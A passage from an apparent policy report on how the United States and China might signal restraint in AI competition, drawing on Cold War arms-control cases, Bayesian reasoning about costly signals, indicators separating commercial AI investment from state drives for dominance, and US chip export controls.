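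This deception overlapped in time with the Soviet programme, but there is some evidence that it did not cause the programme. CISSM found no mention of the deception in the available Politburo documents or in any account of the 1971 memorandum that proposed the programme, and no informant had heard of the deception. The evidence is not conclusive, because the military's own records remain closed.

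#### Other reasons for the Soviet programme

Most of the causes of the Soviet decision had little to do with Nixon. The biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov wanted money for molecular biology, which had suffered because Stalin and Khrushchev supported the false theories of the agronomist Trofim Lysenko. Colleagues quoted Ovchinnikov as saying that the Central Committee would pay nothing for ten new medicines but would fully support one weapon. Zilinskas is unsure whether the quotation is genuine, but nearly all the former weapons scientists he and Leitenberg interviewed regarded Ovchinnikov as the programme's most influential advocate.

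His ally in the General Staff was General Yefim Smirnov, who had run the older programme and had to defend it against officers who thought nuclear weapons made it unnecessary. A claim that the Americans were secretly applying genetic engineering to weapons was useful to both men. Zilinskas also lists other factors: the existing weapons bureaucracy, a civilian biotechnology industry that could provide cover, the military's habit of copying Western technology, fear of American and Chinese strength, and a good chance of keeping the programme secret.

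CISSM raises a different possibility, that some Soviet leaders believed Nixon, concluded that the Americans had stopped, and saw a chance to gain an advantage that nobody else had. On this reading, the signal failed because it was convincing. The two explanations correspond to the two games described earlier. Better proof of American restraint might have changed the Soviet choice in a trust dilemma, but in a prisoner's dilemma it would only have confirmed that the Soviet Union could race unopposed.

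The available evidence cannot settle which explanation is right, because the main Soviet documents are still secret and the scientists who talked were not cleared to know about decisions at the top. Different explanations may also be true of different officials. Disbelief probably mattered most as an argument that the programme's advocates could use on doubters.

Nixon's signal also had a weakness that better inspection would not have fixed. The United States kept its nuclear arsenal and said that biological weapons were not militarily useful, so an aggressive American government could have given them up too. Zilinskas suggests that this explanation may have encouraged the Soviet officers who wanted to abandon biological weapons, which would mean that Nixon's low opinion of the weapons persuaded Moscow more than his good intentions did.

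### The false signal that Moscow sent in return

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention to pass as a state that would comply with it. When it ratified the treaty in 1975, it declared that it possessed no biological weapons. The verification provisions had been dropped, so a cheating state could make that declaration at almost no risk.

Washington became suspicious, particularly after an accident at a military laboratory caused an anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk in 1979. The Carter and Reagan administrations made six or seven formal protests. According to CISSM, the Soviet foreign ministry replied by accusing the Americans of harming the convention and destroying détente. The West learned the programme's true scale only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its main institutes, defected in 1989.

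The prospect of inspection had more effect than the protests did. By November 1986, the Politburo was setting a timetable to destroy the stockpiles and the equipment for filling weapons, because it expected a chemical weapons treaty to bring foreign inspectors. Even then, the military obtained repeated extensions, and advanced research continued.

In May 1990, Lev Zaikov, the Central Committee secretary responsible for the defence industry, sent Mikhail Gorbachev a three-page memorandum on the Soviet biological weapons programme. According to CISSM, it contained some disinformation and claimed that the United States was doing the same thing. Gorbachev was still receiving this false account twenty years after Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons.

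### Gorbachev's troop cuts, 1988

On 7 December 1988, Gorbachev told the United Nations General Assembly that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 people, about a tenth, within two years, without asking for anything in return. By 1991 it would withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary and disband them. Soviet forces in those three countries would shrink by 50,000 troops and 5,000 tanks and lose their assault-landing and river-crossing units. Across Eastern Europe and the European part of the Soviet Union, the cuts would total 10,000 tanks, 8,500 artillery systems and 800 combat aircraft.

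This was a much stronger signal than Nixon's. NATO most feared a sudden armoured attack across Germany, which would require tanks and river-crossing equipment. A Soviet Union that wanted only to defend itself could spare them more easily than one planning to invade. The West could also check much of the promise by itself. Satellites could show the divisions leaving known bases, and in April 1989 reporters saw the first tanks leave Hungary. The reduction of 500,000 people across the whole country was harder to count. Moscow could have sent tanks back, but rebuilding disbanded divisions would have taken time and been difficult to hide.

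American officials still hesitated. George H. W. Bush became president in January 1989 and ordered a review of policy towards Moscow. That month his national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, said on television that he did not think the Cold War was over and that Gorbachev might be trying to make trouble within the Western alliance. An intelligence estimate in April, *Soviet Policy Toward the West*, recorded a split among analysts. Some thought Gorbachev's changes were mainly a way to gain breathing space, while others saw a fundamental rethinking of Soviet interests.

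In May 1989, five months after the speech, Bush announced that he wanted to move beyond containing the Soviet Union, though he asked for further deeds as proof. Later that month he proposed that the two superpowers each limit their troops stationed in Europe to 275,000. He and Gorbachev met at Malta in December, after the Berlin Wall had opened and Moscow had let communist governments fall without sending in its army. It is hard to say how much the troop cuts changed American minds, since the events in Eastern Europe were even stronger evidence.

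The sceptics were wrong to dismiss the cuts, but they had some reason to be careful, because a state that is sincere about one weapon may still be lying about another. Gorbachev's government was reducing its tank forces while continuing to develop biological weapons and telling other countries that its biological programme was purely defensive.

A delay of five months did little harm in 1989, because the balance of conventional forces changed slowly. The same delay would matter more in AI if a decisive lead can emerge within months, as some expect. A government that waits to signal restraint until its rival is alarmed may not leave the rival enough time to change its mind.

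### What leaders and analysts notice

The split in the American government fits what the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo calls selective attention in *Knowing the Adversary* (2014). She studied how British officials judged Nazi Germany in the 1930s and how the Carter and Reagan administrations judged the Soviet Union. Leaders relied heavily on vivid information, especially impressions from personal meetings, and on what they already believed about the adversary. Intelligence agencies concentrated on military capabilities, which they had the staff and methods to count.

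Her cases suggest that a summit may change a president's mind but not the intelligence agencies' assessment, and that visible cuts in hardware may do the reverse. But the cases come from only three periods, and all the observers were American or British, so it is uncertain how far the pattern holds in Beijing.

Intelligence agencies can make serious mistakes even when they are counting hardware. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* recalls the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when many American experts thought the Soviet Union had pulled ahead in intercontinental missiles. A 1961 intelligence estimate put the Soviet total at four, against about forty American ones. The Army and Navy had disagreed with the alarming forecasts, but policymakers gave their views little weight. Cummings, an AI expert cited in the article, warns that advances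 in AI are relatively easy to fake, so a rival might also mistake a bluff for a race.

Existing beliefs also affect how people read costly public signals. "The Price of Peace" (2020), by Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, reports two survey experiments with members of the American public, set in the context of the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. The people who became more trusting after such a signal tended to be those who had needed reassurance least, so the signal pushed hawks and doves further apart.

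The Bayesian example from the previous section shows how this can happen even when two people start with the same estimate. A dove who thinks few racing states would send the signal becomes much less worried when she sees it, while a hawk who thinks most of them would send it hardly changes his mind. More of the same signal will do little to persuade him, but he might be persuaded by evidence that a racing state could not easily fake the signal.

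Patell and Guest cite Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021) for the finding that a reputation for restraint makes a state's assurances more credible. They suggest that a rival may be readier to believe a state that has behaved well before, and that such a state has more reputation to lose. A government that needs to reassure a rival quickly cannot build that reputation in a few months. Nor can it count on voters to enforce its word, given the experiments that found they punish leaders little or not at all for breaking assurances.

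All of this evidence concerns weapons other than AI, and much of it comes from ordinary citizens rather than officials, but one observation about AI points in the same direction. Patell and Guest quote a study by Xiao (2025), which found that Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, a private company, as an extension of American state power. They were reacting to AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. If a game-playing program could look like an instrument of the state, a rival would probably also give a hostile reading to a government's statements about its AI companies.

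### Working rules for a sender

The best-supported rule for signaling restraint is to give up something that the rival fears and that an aggressive state would badly want to keep. Gorbachev's tank cuts met this standard much better than Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons did. Two cases cannot prove the rule, but it is consistent with the theory of costly signals.

A state signalling restraint should also prepare to be accused of moving the forbidden work elsewhere. In AI, that means offering evidence about undeclared data centres and private companies as well as the site it has closed. The Soviet story about American universities is a strong warning of this risk, though no one can be sure that wider inspections would have changed Moscow's decision.

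Evidence of restraint should reach several parts of the rival government directly, through personal contact with leaders and indicators that analysts can count. If the only channel runs through an intelligence service that benefits from exaggerating the threat, the signal may never reach the people who decide. Yarhi-Milo's research and the Soviet case give this rule only moderate support because much about Soviet decisions remains secret.

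A state that signals restraint should make sure its other activities do not contradict the signal. The available evidence does not show that the American deception of 1969 to 1971 did any damage. Even so, a government gains little by publicly renouncing a weapon while its agents tell the rival that the work continues. Checking covert operations and military publications for such contradictions takes little effort.

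Analysts agree less about how large the first step should be. *Toward A 'Reassurance Spiral' in US-China Relations* (Freeman, 2025) recommends that Washington and Beijing begin with politically easy unilateral steps, many of them just statements by leaders, and build towards harder ones as the other side responds. *US-China Reassurance* (He, 2025) also starts with public commitments but calls for deeds to follow, and warns that a rival may see reassurance as weakness. Both are policy proposals, and neither tests how a suspicious government would react.

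Freeman's cost ratings measure how politically difficult a step is for the sender. She rates talks on military AI as difficult for Washington and easy for Beijing, but either government could attend them while still racing. Small steps may help open a conversation, but they are unlikely to persuade a hawk. An official who begins with them should have a more demanding step ready before the rival concludes that it will get only words.

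## Telling commercial AI investment from a state drive for dominance

Before choosing a signal, a government should work out what its rival already sees. In AI, that is mostly companies raising money, building data centres and selling software. The companies may simply want profit, or a state may be using them to seek a decisive strategic advantage. Either way, they need the same chips, engineers and electricity.

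### Why AI is hard to read from outside

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) argues that two variables explain why states have managed to limit some technologies with both civilian and military uses but not others. The first, distinguishability, is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. The second, integration, is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use it.

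A technology's military versions are easier to tell apart from its civilian ones if they look different, are made separately, operate in different places, or take a long time to convert from civilian versions. Battleships in the 1920s had large guns and heavy armour that merchant ships lacked. A uranium enrichment plant, by contrast, can produce material for a power station or a bomb. Integration is high when a technology has many uses and each additional unit is cheap.

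If military and civilian uses of a technology are hard to tell apart, inspectors have to look more closely to catch cheating. If the technology is widely used, a close inspection may expose weapons and trade secrets that the agreement does not cover.

| | Narrow use | Use throughout the armed forces and economy |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Best prospects for arms control, as with long-range missiles | Modest prospects: states rely on their own intelligence or restricted inspections, as with warships |
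| **Hard to tell apart** | Modest prospects: states accept intrusive inspections, as with nuclear plants | "Dead zone": states reject most agreements, as with anti-satellite weapons |

Vaynman and Volpe tested the theory on 24 weapon technologies and found agreements on almost none of those in the dead zone. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that it could not verify a full ban on anti-satellite weapons, because some systems built for other missions could also attack satellites. It added that inspections might reveal too much. Three years later, the United States and the Soviet Union accepted very intrusive inspections under a treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

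Nuclear power shows how inspection can reassure a rival when a technology has few uses. In 1967 West German officials worried that inspectors would steal industrial secrets from their nuclear plants, but mentioned no wider military risk. They also recognised that inspections would give Moscow less reason to attack by letting it confirm that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb.

Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone. They expect any sign of a system's purpose to lie deep in its code, and governments to refuse access to that code because the same technology will be used across so much of their armed forces and industry. In a 2025 chapter for Perry World House and RAND, they add that AI may also make it harder to tell whether other technologies are civilian or military. Retraining a model might turn civilian drones into military ones in hours, and a crewless warship could look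 like a cargo vessel.

The theory's conclusion that efforts to control AI will face insurmountable challenges is probably too strong. For example, a cap on total compute would apply to military and civilian work alike, so inspectors would not have to tell them apart. But the theory does explain why even a visit to a new data centre might not reveal its purpose.

### Indicators a rival can use

The money, orders and rules around AI are better evidence of whether a project is commercial or a state drive for dominance than the machines are. The indicators below are based on what each kind of project would need, but nobody has tested them as a set on past cases.

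| Indicator | In a commercial boom | In a state drive | What could mislead an observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Investors, lenders and profitable companies | The treasury, state banks or lenders with state guarantees | Governments also subsidise ordinary industries |
| Who the customers are | Businesses and consumers | Ministries and armed forces, or nobody outside the project | Companies sometimes hold back a model because they think it unsafe |
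| Who sets priorities | Managers who follow demand | Officials who set targets for what the models must do, and by when | Politicians take credit for private plans |
| Secrecy | Companies guard trade secrets but launch products often | The best models and researchers disappear from public view | Companies also tighten security against theft |
| State equity or compulsion | Small stakes and voluntary agreements | Control of boards, compulsory orders or forced mergers | A government may rescue a failing company |
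| Security clearances | A few staff who work on government contracts | Most of the frontier research team | Companies may vet staff to keep out spies |
| Power and chips | They go to whoever pays most | The state gives them to one project ahead of paying customers | A government may speed up grid connections for every data centre |

These indicators differ greatly in how well they distinguish a state drive from a commercial boom. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an analyst puts the chance of a state drive at 30 per cent and expects to see large new data centres in 90 per cent of state drives and 80 per cent of commercial booms. Seeing them should raise the estimate only to about 33 per cent, so a count of data centres is weak evidence of a state drive. Suppose instead that the analyst learns the government has taken chips from paying customers and given them to a secret project. If that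 happens in half of state drives but only 5 per cent of booms, the estimate should rise to about 81 per cent.

An analyst also needs to know what is normal in the country. The Chinese government finances many industries and owns shares in many companies, so state funding of AI is weaker evidence of a drive for dominance there than it would be in the United States. A sudden change from a country's usual practice is better evidence than the practice itself.

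Even clear evidence of whether AI investment is commercial or state-driven would not settle whether a state is seeking a decisive strategic advantage. A state may fund AI to improve its hospitals and factories, or because it fears falling behind. And a purely commercial boom could still produce a decisive advantage.

### The United States

By most of these indicators, the American build-out looks commercial. Tom's Hardware reports in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* that the four companies planned to raise their capital spending by 77 per cent in a year. Anthropic's annualised revenue was above $65 billion at the end of July, according to Reuters in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026). Axios puts OpenAI's near $70 billion in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026), but it relies on unnamed sources,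 so that figure is less certain. The 2025 military awards that Patell and Guest mention had a ceiling of $200 million, well under 1 per cent of either company's annualised revenue.

Commercial motives are enough to explain why the four companies are spending several times the two developers' revenue, without assuming a secret state purpose. The four also have large cloud and advertising businesses, and their investors are betting on growth.

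The US government's role is harder to interpret. In January 2025, OpenAI, the Japanese investment company SoftBank and other partners launched Stargate, a data-centre venture that plans to invest up to $500 billion over four years. The money is private, but President Trump announced the venture at the White House and promised to help it get electricity. In August 2025 his administration also agreed to take a stake of about 10 per cent in the chipmaker Intel. Such a stake is unusual for the US government, though Intel was struggling and is not a leading developer of AI models.

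The Genesis Mission is a state programme that Trump created by executive order in November 2025. He put it under the Department of Energy, whose laboratories also design nuclear weapons. The department is to combine its supercomputers with federal scientific data in a single AI platform. The order compares the effort to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. That comparison could reasonably alarm a Chinese analyst, but the order's stated purpose is scientific research, and it does not direct anyone to build superintelligence.

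On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). This is some evidence against a state drive for dominance, because a government that already commanded its AI companies would not need to ask them to volunteer. But the Associated Press reports in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that Trump planned to name someone to oversee the accord. A rival could see that as a first step towards state direction.

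There is strong evidence that companies are paying for the AI boom and selling to ordinary customers. This is weaker evidence that the US government is restrained, because a government that expects to use the companies' models later has little reason to pay for them now.

### China and the dispute over what it is racing for

China's main published AI policy promotes widespread use. In August 2025 its cabinet, the State Council, issued the "AI+" plan, which aims for more than 70 per cent adoption of AI agents and AI-equipped devices by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. The Daily Jagran (2026) draws the common contrast: many American companies are investing in frontier models and aiming for AGI, while China concentrates on adoption, industry and cheap open-weight models.

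Some American institutions disagree. The US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended in 2024 that the United States set up a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. This recommendation makes most sense if China is a serious competitor in the race to AGI. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* (2025) describes another way China might reach AGI, in which the AI systems that the city of Wuhan is putting into industry and public administration become more general by learning from the real world. If that is right, promoting AI adoption could itself be a way of pursuing AGI.

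Statements from Chinese companies and officials support both sides. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said his company's goal is AGI. At the World AI Conference in July 2026, Shanghai's vice-mayor Chen Jie said the city wanted breakthroughs in cutting-edge models and chips as well as wider use of AI, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI integration, wider use will empower industries* (2026).

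State funding does not settle the dispute either, because chips can run factory robots or train a frontier model. The third round of China's national chip fund, set up in 2024, has 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), and a national AI fund followed in 2025 with 60 billion yuan. Private companies also spend heavily. In February 2025, Alibaba announced plans to invest at least 380 billion yuan in AI and cloud computing over three years.

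The published evidence suggests that AI adoption is Beijing's main priority, though some Chinese companies also pursue AGI with varying amounts of state help. But a country short of advanced chips has good reason to stress adoption whatever its long-term aims, so China's behaviour might change if its supply improved. An American analyst should give more weight to a shift in who gets the scarce chips than to another adoption target. For example, if Beijing took chips from Alibaba's cloud customers and gave them to one closed laboratory, it would be much harder to believe that adoption was its main priority.

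### What the two leaders say

Official American language does little to reassure rivals. The White House's July 2025 AI action plan is titled *Winning the Race*, and in its opening statement Trump calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". A reader in Beijing could reasonably see a threat in those words, even though most of the plan concerns ordinary matters such as permits, exports and adoption, and dominating a technology market is not the same as having power over every rival.

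Trump told leaders at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 that the United States was the world leader in superintelligence and opposed "any form of globalist regulation", as Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* reports. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) explains that Trump and his officials use "superintelligence" to mean AI in general. A rival could easily take the word in its technical sense and think Washington was claiming to have already built machines far more capable than people.

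Xi Jinping sounded more cooperative in Shanghai in July, when he said that AI should not be "a solo performance by any single country" (Fortune, 2026). In the same speech, he objected to countries "overstretching" national security, a complaint about American restrictions on technology. DigiChina's *Forum* describes the conference where he spoke as a place for Beijing to pitch an alternative model of AI development. China would want the leading country to share its technology whether it was showing restraint or was behind in a race it was trying to win.

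By the tests set out earlier, such statements from either leader reveal little about intent. Trump could be boasting because he wants lasting supremacy or because he wants investment and votes. Some statements do more harm than others, though, because a restrained government that talks of dominance gives hawks in the rival state something to quote.

The two governments have also started to form rival groups around their positions. In July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. On 15 November 2026, the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration, which covers sensitive technologies and supply chains. Joining such a group is a greater commitment than making a speech, but it mainly shows whom each government wants to work with. Either group could be used for ordinary trade or for a contest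 for supremacy.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua instead reported that Xi had told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Even on Bessent's account, the agreement concerns how a military uses AI, so a state could keep it and still seek a decisive advantage.

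### How each side reads the other's companies

The US government often treats Chinese companies as extensions of the state, much as Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind after AlphaGo. The subtitle of *DeepSeek Unmasked*, a House committee report from April 2025, calls DeepSeek the Communist Party's "latest tool" for spying and stealing. In January 2025, the Pentagon added Tencent, best known for games and the messaging app WeChat, to its list of Chinese military companies. Tencent said this was a mistake.

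These readings have some basis. Patell and Guest point out that a government can buy strategically important AI from companies that remain independent, and that its ties with them may become closer. They add that a rival may believe close ties exist even when they don't. An analyst should therefore look for specific links, such as an order, a contract or an official with power over research, and should not count a company's nationality as one.

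Karl Mueller, a political scientist who also contributed to the Perry World House and RAND volume, warns that foreign audiences can nearly always find words or actions that fit their suspicions. If he is right, a Chinese official who already expects an American bid for dominance will give more weight to the Manhattan Project comparison than to the sales figures.

### Making the difference legible

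Vaynman and Volpe propose making military AI easier to recognise. Governments could require it to run on special hardware or isolated networks, or to carry a digital watermark. The Cold War offers a partial precedent. In the early 1960s the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in similar ways. By the 1970s the missiles were in hardened underground silos at remote sites, while civilian space rockets still stood above ground at launch centres. Military planners wanted missiles that could survive an attack, and space agencies wanted to lift heavier payloads, but the changes also happened to let each side tell the two apart.

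To enforce such standards for AI, Vaynman and Volpe suggest a "cartel" of leading states and companies. Companies might join to win government business or keep access to valuable markets. Members would supply advanced military AI only to countries that followed the rules. The proposal could help with agreements on AI weapons, but it does not solve the problem of dominance, because a watermark identifies only the systems that a government admits are military. A state might gain its advantage from an unmarked model that was first used in commercial office software.

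A government could do more by publishing the facts behind the indicators. It could disclose:

- its spending on frontier models, and its share of each developer's revenue
- any shares it holds in AI companies, with the powers that come with them
- every order that gives a project priority for chips or electricity
- how many frontier researchers hold security clearances

A rival could compare some of these figures with audited company accounts and with what investors know. Publishing them would do a restrained state little harm beyond some embarrassment and the loss of a few real secrets. A racing state could leave out its classified spending, but it would have to keep the false figures consistent with everything else its rival could see. Observability is medium at best, the burden on a racing state is low, and reversibility is high because a government can stop publishing.

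Leaders could also choose their words more carefully. Mueller advises a state that is ahead to avoid overselling the military potential of AGI. He doubts that Washington can do much about the general impression of AGI, since companies have strong reasons to talk it up to investors and are much louder than the government. But the government can at least control its own titles and speeches, and officials should not say "superintelligence" to a rival that fears it when they mean "AI".

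Another option is to focus on what states do with AI systems rather than what the systems are for. Vaynman and Volpe suggest this for technologies in the dead zone, because a state can observe an attack or an intrusion without inspecting anyone's code. They accept that the victim can then respond only after the damage is done. That may be tolerable for a cyber-attack, but if the first visible act is the use of a decisive advantage, the victim may be unable to respond at all.

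All these measures are limited by a government's ability to take over private AI. The United States has the Defense Production Act, written in 1950 to let presidents put defence orders ahead of private ones. In 2023 President Biden used it to require companies to report on their most powerful models. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations to cooperate with intelligence work, and the Communist Party can also pressure companies informally in many ways. Honest accounts can show that a laboratory works for its customers today, but a government can take control of a model much faster than a factory can switch to making different products.

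A government could make a state takeover of a frontier AI developer slower and easier to see by requiring a legislative vote, public notice and court review before it could direct the developer's research or take control of its models. These rules would give a rival some warning if the government still obeyed them in a crisis, when it would have the most reason to break them. They would be more believable in the United States than in China, where the courts answer to the Communist Party.

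## Chip export controls that rivals read as a bid for lasting superiority

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to the chips used to train and run advanced AI models. American officials say they want to keep dangerous technology away from a rival's armed forces, while Chinese officials say Washington wants to hold China back. Beijing would weigh any American attempt to signal restraint against these rules.

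### What the controls cover

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the controls by requiring exporters to get licences. It applies a "presumption of denial" to most restricted sales to China, meaning applicants should expect a refusal. The licence requirement also covers many chips made abroad with American technology.

The first rule, of 7 October 2022, covered advanced AI chips, computers containing them, and equipment for making advanced chips in China. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, responded with slightly weaker chips for Chinese customers. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) changed the performance thresholds to cover those chips. The Bureau also added licence requirements for shipments to more than 40 countries to prevent resale to China, according to Nikkei Asia's *Nvidia and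 other chip stocks sink after new U.S. export curbs*. In December 2024 it added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, and blacklisted more companies. China retaliated by banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States (Holland & Knight, 2024).

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued in the last days of the Biden administration, was the broadest rule. It required licences for advanced chips worldwide and sorted countries into three tiers, with China in the lowest. It also controlled the weights of some closed AI models for the first time. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

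Trump's policy on selling chips to China itself changed direction several times. In April 2025 his administration stopped sales of the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier limits. In July it reversed the ban, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from these sales. In December Trump said he would allow sales of the much more powerful H200 in return for 25 per cent of the revenue.

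In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review of applications to sell the H200 and similar chips. Exporters had to show that the sales would not delay American orders, and they could ship no more than half as many units of a product to China and Macau as to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory had to test samples, and Chinese buyers had to screen anyone who used the chips remotely. By 17 November, Nvidia had stopped shipping its licensed H200-class products to China, according to Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump's chip remarks*.

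Chinese companies could also get compute by renting time on advanced chips in foreign data centres. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that such renting could supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), released on 16 November, restricts Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. It took effect on the 19th, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. Advanced chips now need a licence if they are for a data centre anywhere in the world that gives Chinese-headquartered companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies the operations a chip can perform by the length of the numbers it works on. The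 threshold equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), and operators already above it have 90 days to get a licence.

The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, because the Bureau thinks smugglers are more likely to divert chips from there. American companies are exempt. The rule also makes it harder for chip designers in restricted countries to use foreign factories, and formally repeals the Biden rule of January 2025.

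### Military denial or permanent containment

The case for the first reading rests on the Bureau's published aims. In its rule on chipmaking tools, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) said it wanted to make it harder for countries under American arms embargoes to modernise their armed forces and violate human rights. Broad rules can serve a narrow military purpose, because a model that a civilian company trains may also be useful to an army.

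The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* disputes this justification. It argues that the Chinese companies building the most advanced models are civilian, with little or no connection to the military, and that no military-linked company would send sensitive data to a foreign cloud. The second point is weaker than it looks, because a company could train a general model abroad without sensitive data, then bring the weights home for the military to adapt.

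The Bureau's language has also broadened. In the November 2026 rule, it says it wants to stop companies from countries of concern using American chips to train advanced models, whether or not those models have a military use. It exempts recommendation systems for online shops and social media, which it considers less threatening. The official text calls the restricted products "Super Intelligence" chips, and a Chinese reader who took the term literally could conclude that Washington means to keep superintelligence for itself.

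*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), a speech by President Biden's adviser three weeks before the first rule, is the official statement that best supports the containment reading. Sullivan said the United States had previously used a "sliding scale", under which it needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead in key technologies. But for foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, he said, "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible". He also praised the effect of export controls on Russia and described them as a way to impose costs on adversaries.

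Under the old policy, a country two generations ahead could let its rival advance as it advanced itself, but the goal of as large a lead as possible has no such stopping point. Sullivan was speaking only about chips in his 2022 speech, and in April 2023 he called the controls tailored measures and denied that they were a technology blockade. In a later interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he described the policy as "compete like hell" while managing the competition to avoid conflict. But a nervous government in Beijing would have reason to remember the 2022 speech, because the controls kept growing after it.

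Trump's officials used similar language even when they relaxed the rules. The January 2026 rule on the H200 cites the need to maintain American "technological superiority". The Bureau said its conditions should ensure that China's advanced computing capabilities "do not exceed the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States".

### What Beijing says and what it may believe

China's public response to the November rule was hostile but conventional. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called it "typical economic coercion" and an abuse of national security, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures but also asked for consultation. Both ministries complained mainly about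 damage to Chinese companies, trade and supply chains.

Guo had been blunter about the Biden rule in January 2025. Shine's *China to take actions to safeguard interests against US AI restrictions* reports that he accused Washington of trying to keep its hegemony by creating hierarchies in AI, and raised the prospect of a new Cold War in technology. This comes closest to accusing the United States of seeking lasting dominance, but Beijing would have reason to say this even if it were worried only about trade.

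Chinese scholars quoted in state media are not much better evidence of private views. In *Global Times*' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*, Chen Hong of East China Normal University calls the policy "technological containment" and attributes it to domestic political pressure and a power struggle between US departments. *Global Times* is a Communist Party newspaper, so he was speaking publicly and with official approval. Still, an official who shared his view would have less reason to see the policy as part of a plan for world domination.

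Some facts support Chen's explanation. According to the Bureau's press release, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this as a sign of a split within the government. Congress had also criticised the Commerce Department for failing to stop chip smuggling.

There is only indirect evidence of what Chinese leaders privately think about a decisive strategic advantage. According to the Cairo Review essay, officials in Beijing know the American argument that the first country to reach AGI will gain such an advantage, but have probably not thought through its implications. China's actions show that it takes the export controls seriously. It has restricted mineral exports at some cost to its own exporters and has helped Huawei build a domestic supply of AI chips. Either fear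 of subjection or a desire for a reliable chip supply for its industries could explain these actions.

### Why the controls reveal little about intentions

The controls are easy to observe as a signal, because the Bureau publishes them and Chinese companies quickly find out what they can no longer buy. They are also expensive for American firms. Overseas markets provide more than 80 per cent of American semiconductor sales and help pay for research, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Comments to BIS on Advanced Computing IFR* (2024). The association represents the companies that lose business, so it has an interest in stressing the cost. Those companies lose less when chips are so scarce that they can sell them to other buyers.

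But this cost does not reassure rivals. Lost sales hurt American companies whether their government is racing or restrained, but a racing government gains more from the wider lead, so it is more willing to accept them. The payment in the earlier example had the same problem, because only the racing state was willing to make it.

Many governments that are not seeking lasting superiority would also impose chip controls. They might fear China's armed forces, fear that China is itself racing, or give in to a legislature that wants tougher rules. Biden and Trump disagreed about much else in AI policy, but both kept the main restrictions. According to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026), the House has passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, and senators have proposed further limits.

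Suppose, using invented numbers, that Beijing starts with a 40 per cent belief that the United States is racing. It thinks a racing American government would have a 95 per cent chance of imposing chip controls, and a restrained one an 80 per cent chance. When Beijing sees the controls, it should raise its estimate that the United States is racing only to about 44 per cent. A rational rival should therefore not treat the controls alone as strong evidence of a bid for dominance.

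A rival can learn more from the scope of the controls and their official justification. Suppose 90 per cent of racing governments would adopt rules against almost all advanced training, with no end date and a stated aim of the largest possible lead, but only 45 per cent of restrained ones would. A rival that had put the chance that the government is racing at 40 per cent should then raise it to 57 per cent. A restrained government that wants controls for military reasons can avoid some of this suspicion by writing narrower rules and describing them more carefully.

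Controls can also make a rival more afraid without changing its view of American intentions, because they affect what the United States is able to do. Taking away much of China's rented compute could help convince Beijing that the United States was on track for a decisive advantage. In the earlier example of preventive action, that change of belief tipped the rival towards war. The Cairo Review essay warns that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI with chips made in Taiwan, it might take action against the island that it would not otherwise consider.

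### Whether a lead makes a slowdown affordable

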